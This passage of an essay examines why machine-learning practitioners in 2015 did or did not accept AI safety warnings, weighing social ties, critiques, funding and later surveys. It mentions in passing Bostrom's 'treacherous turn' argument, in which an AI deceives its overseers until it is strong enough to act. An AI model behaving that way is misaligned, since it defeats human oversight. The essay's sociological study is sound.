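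The same ties can repel outsiders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on Ahmed and colleagues, raises the concern that a close-knit group that has its own jargon and relies heavily on trust and reputation will stop hearing criticism. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports the complaint that the field's links to effective altruism and rationalism, the movement around LessWrong, have made its members think alike and shut other people out.

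Some critics object to the movement's values more than to its manners. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that ideas behind AI safety descend from a second wave of eugenics, and asks whose safety the field is concerned with. Russell's argument about goals would not satisfy these critics, because they dispute which people and harms should come first. An argument's origins can affect who is willing to listen to it, though they don't determine whether it is true.

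The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics researchers has continued. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed more than 6,000 papers and found only fragile links between the two fields. But the quarrel does little to explain the first replies to Musk and Hawking, because both fields took shape mainly from the mid-2010s. Ng and Brooks based their objections on the technology and on how far off they thought the danger was.

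The robustness framing may have done well partly because engineers who resented a warning from celebrities could sign the open letter as members of their own profession. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) presents the letter as part of a campaign by AI researchers themselves. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) proposes a broader framing, in which AI safety is part of the safety of technology in general, and expects this to attract more researchers and funding. That may be right, but a broader definition can bring in new people without changing what anyone thinks about superintelligence.

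Money is a weaker explanation for practitioners' views in 2015 than in later years. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of transformative AI. The 2015 grants came to about $7 million, which could pay for some projects but could hardly have swayed a field in which companies were spending billions.

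Grants don't fully explain where research has gone since then, either. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In governance, the money came before the publications. Grant totals leave out salaries at AI companies, so interpretability researchers may have had more financial encouragement than this comparison suggests.

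### What the later tests can show about 2015

Practitioners in 2015 mostly heard the warnings in two forms. Celebrities used dramatic words and asked people to worry, while colleagues used technical words and asked people to take up research problems. The colleagues got a better reception, but because these differences usually occurred together, we can't tell from the record whether the speaker, the vocabulary or the request was responsible.

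Musk had used the most dramatic words of anyone, yet hundreds of teams applied for his grants. Any dislike they felt for him did not outweigh the appeal of the request, though the money was part of that appeal. LeCun, by contrast, heard the technical version of the argument from colleagues he respected and was not persuaded. He debated the subject with Russell and Bengio on Facebook in 2019, and according to AI Impacts he still denied that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident.

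A count of supporters does not show how many of them the argument persuaded. If 40 of 100 researchers sign a letter, 30 may have already agreed with it and ten may have been persuaded by it, or all 40 may have already agreed.

Deep learning was advancing during the same months. A researcher who saw a captioning program in November 2014 and signed the letter in January might have been responding to the program, the letter or both.

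The later studies partly avoid this difficulty. AI Impacts used the same argument over six years as the technology changed, and found a large shift in responses. Field compared different texts at a single point in time and found no clear effect. Together, the results suggest that what researchers live through affects their views more than which essay they read, but Field's groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of wording.

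Gates and Burns provide better evidence about what practitioners liked to read. Their participants came from the same conferences as the 2016 respondents, plus one more, and disliked the same things practitioners had disliked in 2015, so technical writing by a colleague would probably have had a warmer reception in 2015 too. It is harder to say whether it would have changed more minds. By 2022 researchers had seen large language models and had years to hear the arguments, while many people in 2015 were meeting them for the first time and may have been easier to persuade, like the newcomers at Harvard.

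The 2016 survey is the closest in time to the warnings. Grace and her colleagues asked respondents to judge Russell's passage, but not Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon or Bostrom's argument about a treacherous turn, so nobody knows whether those would have scored lower.
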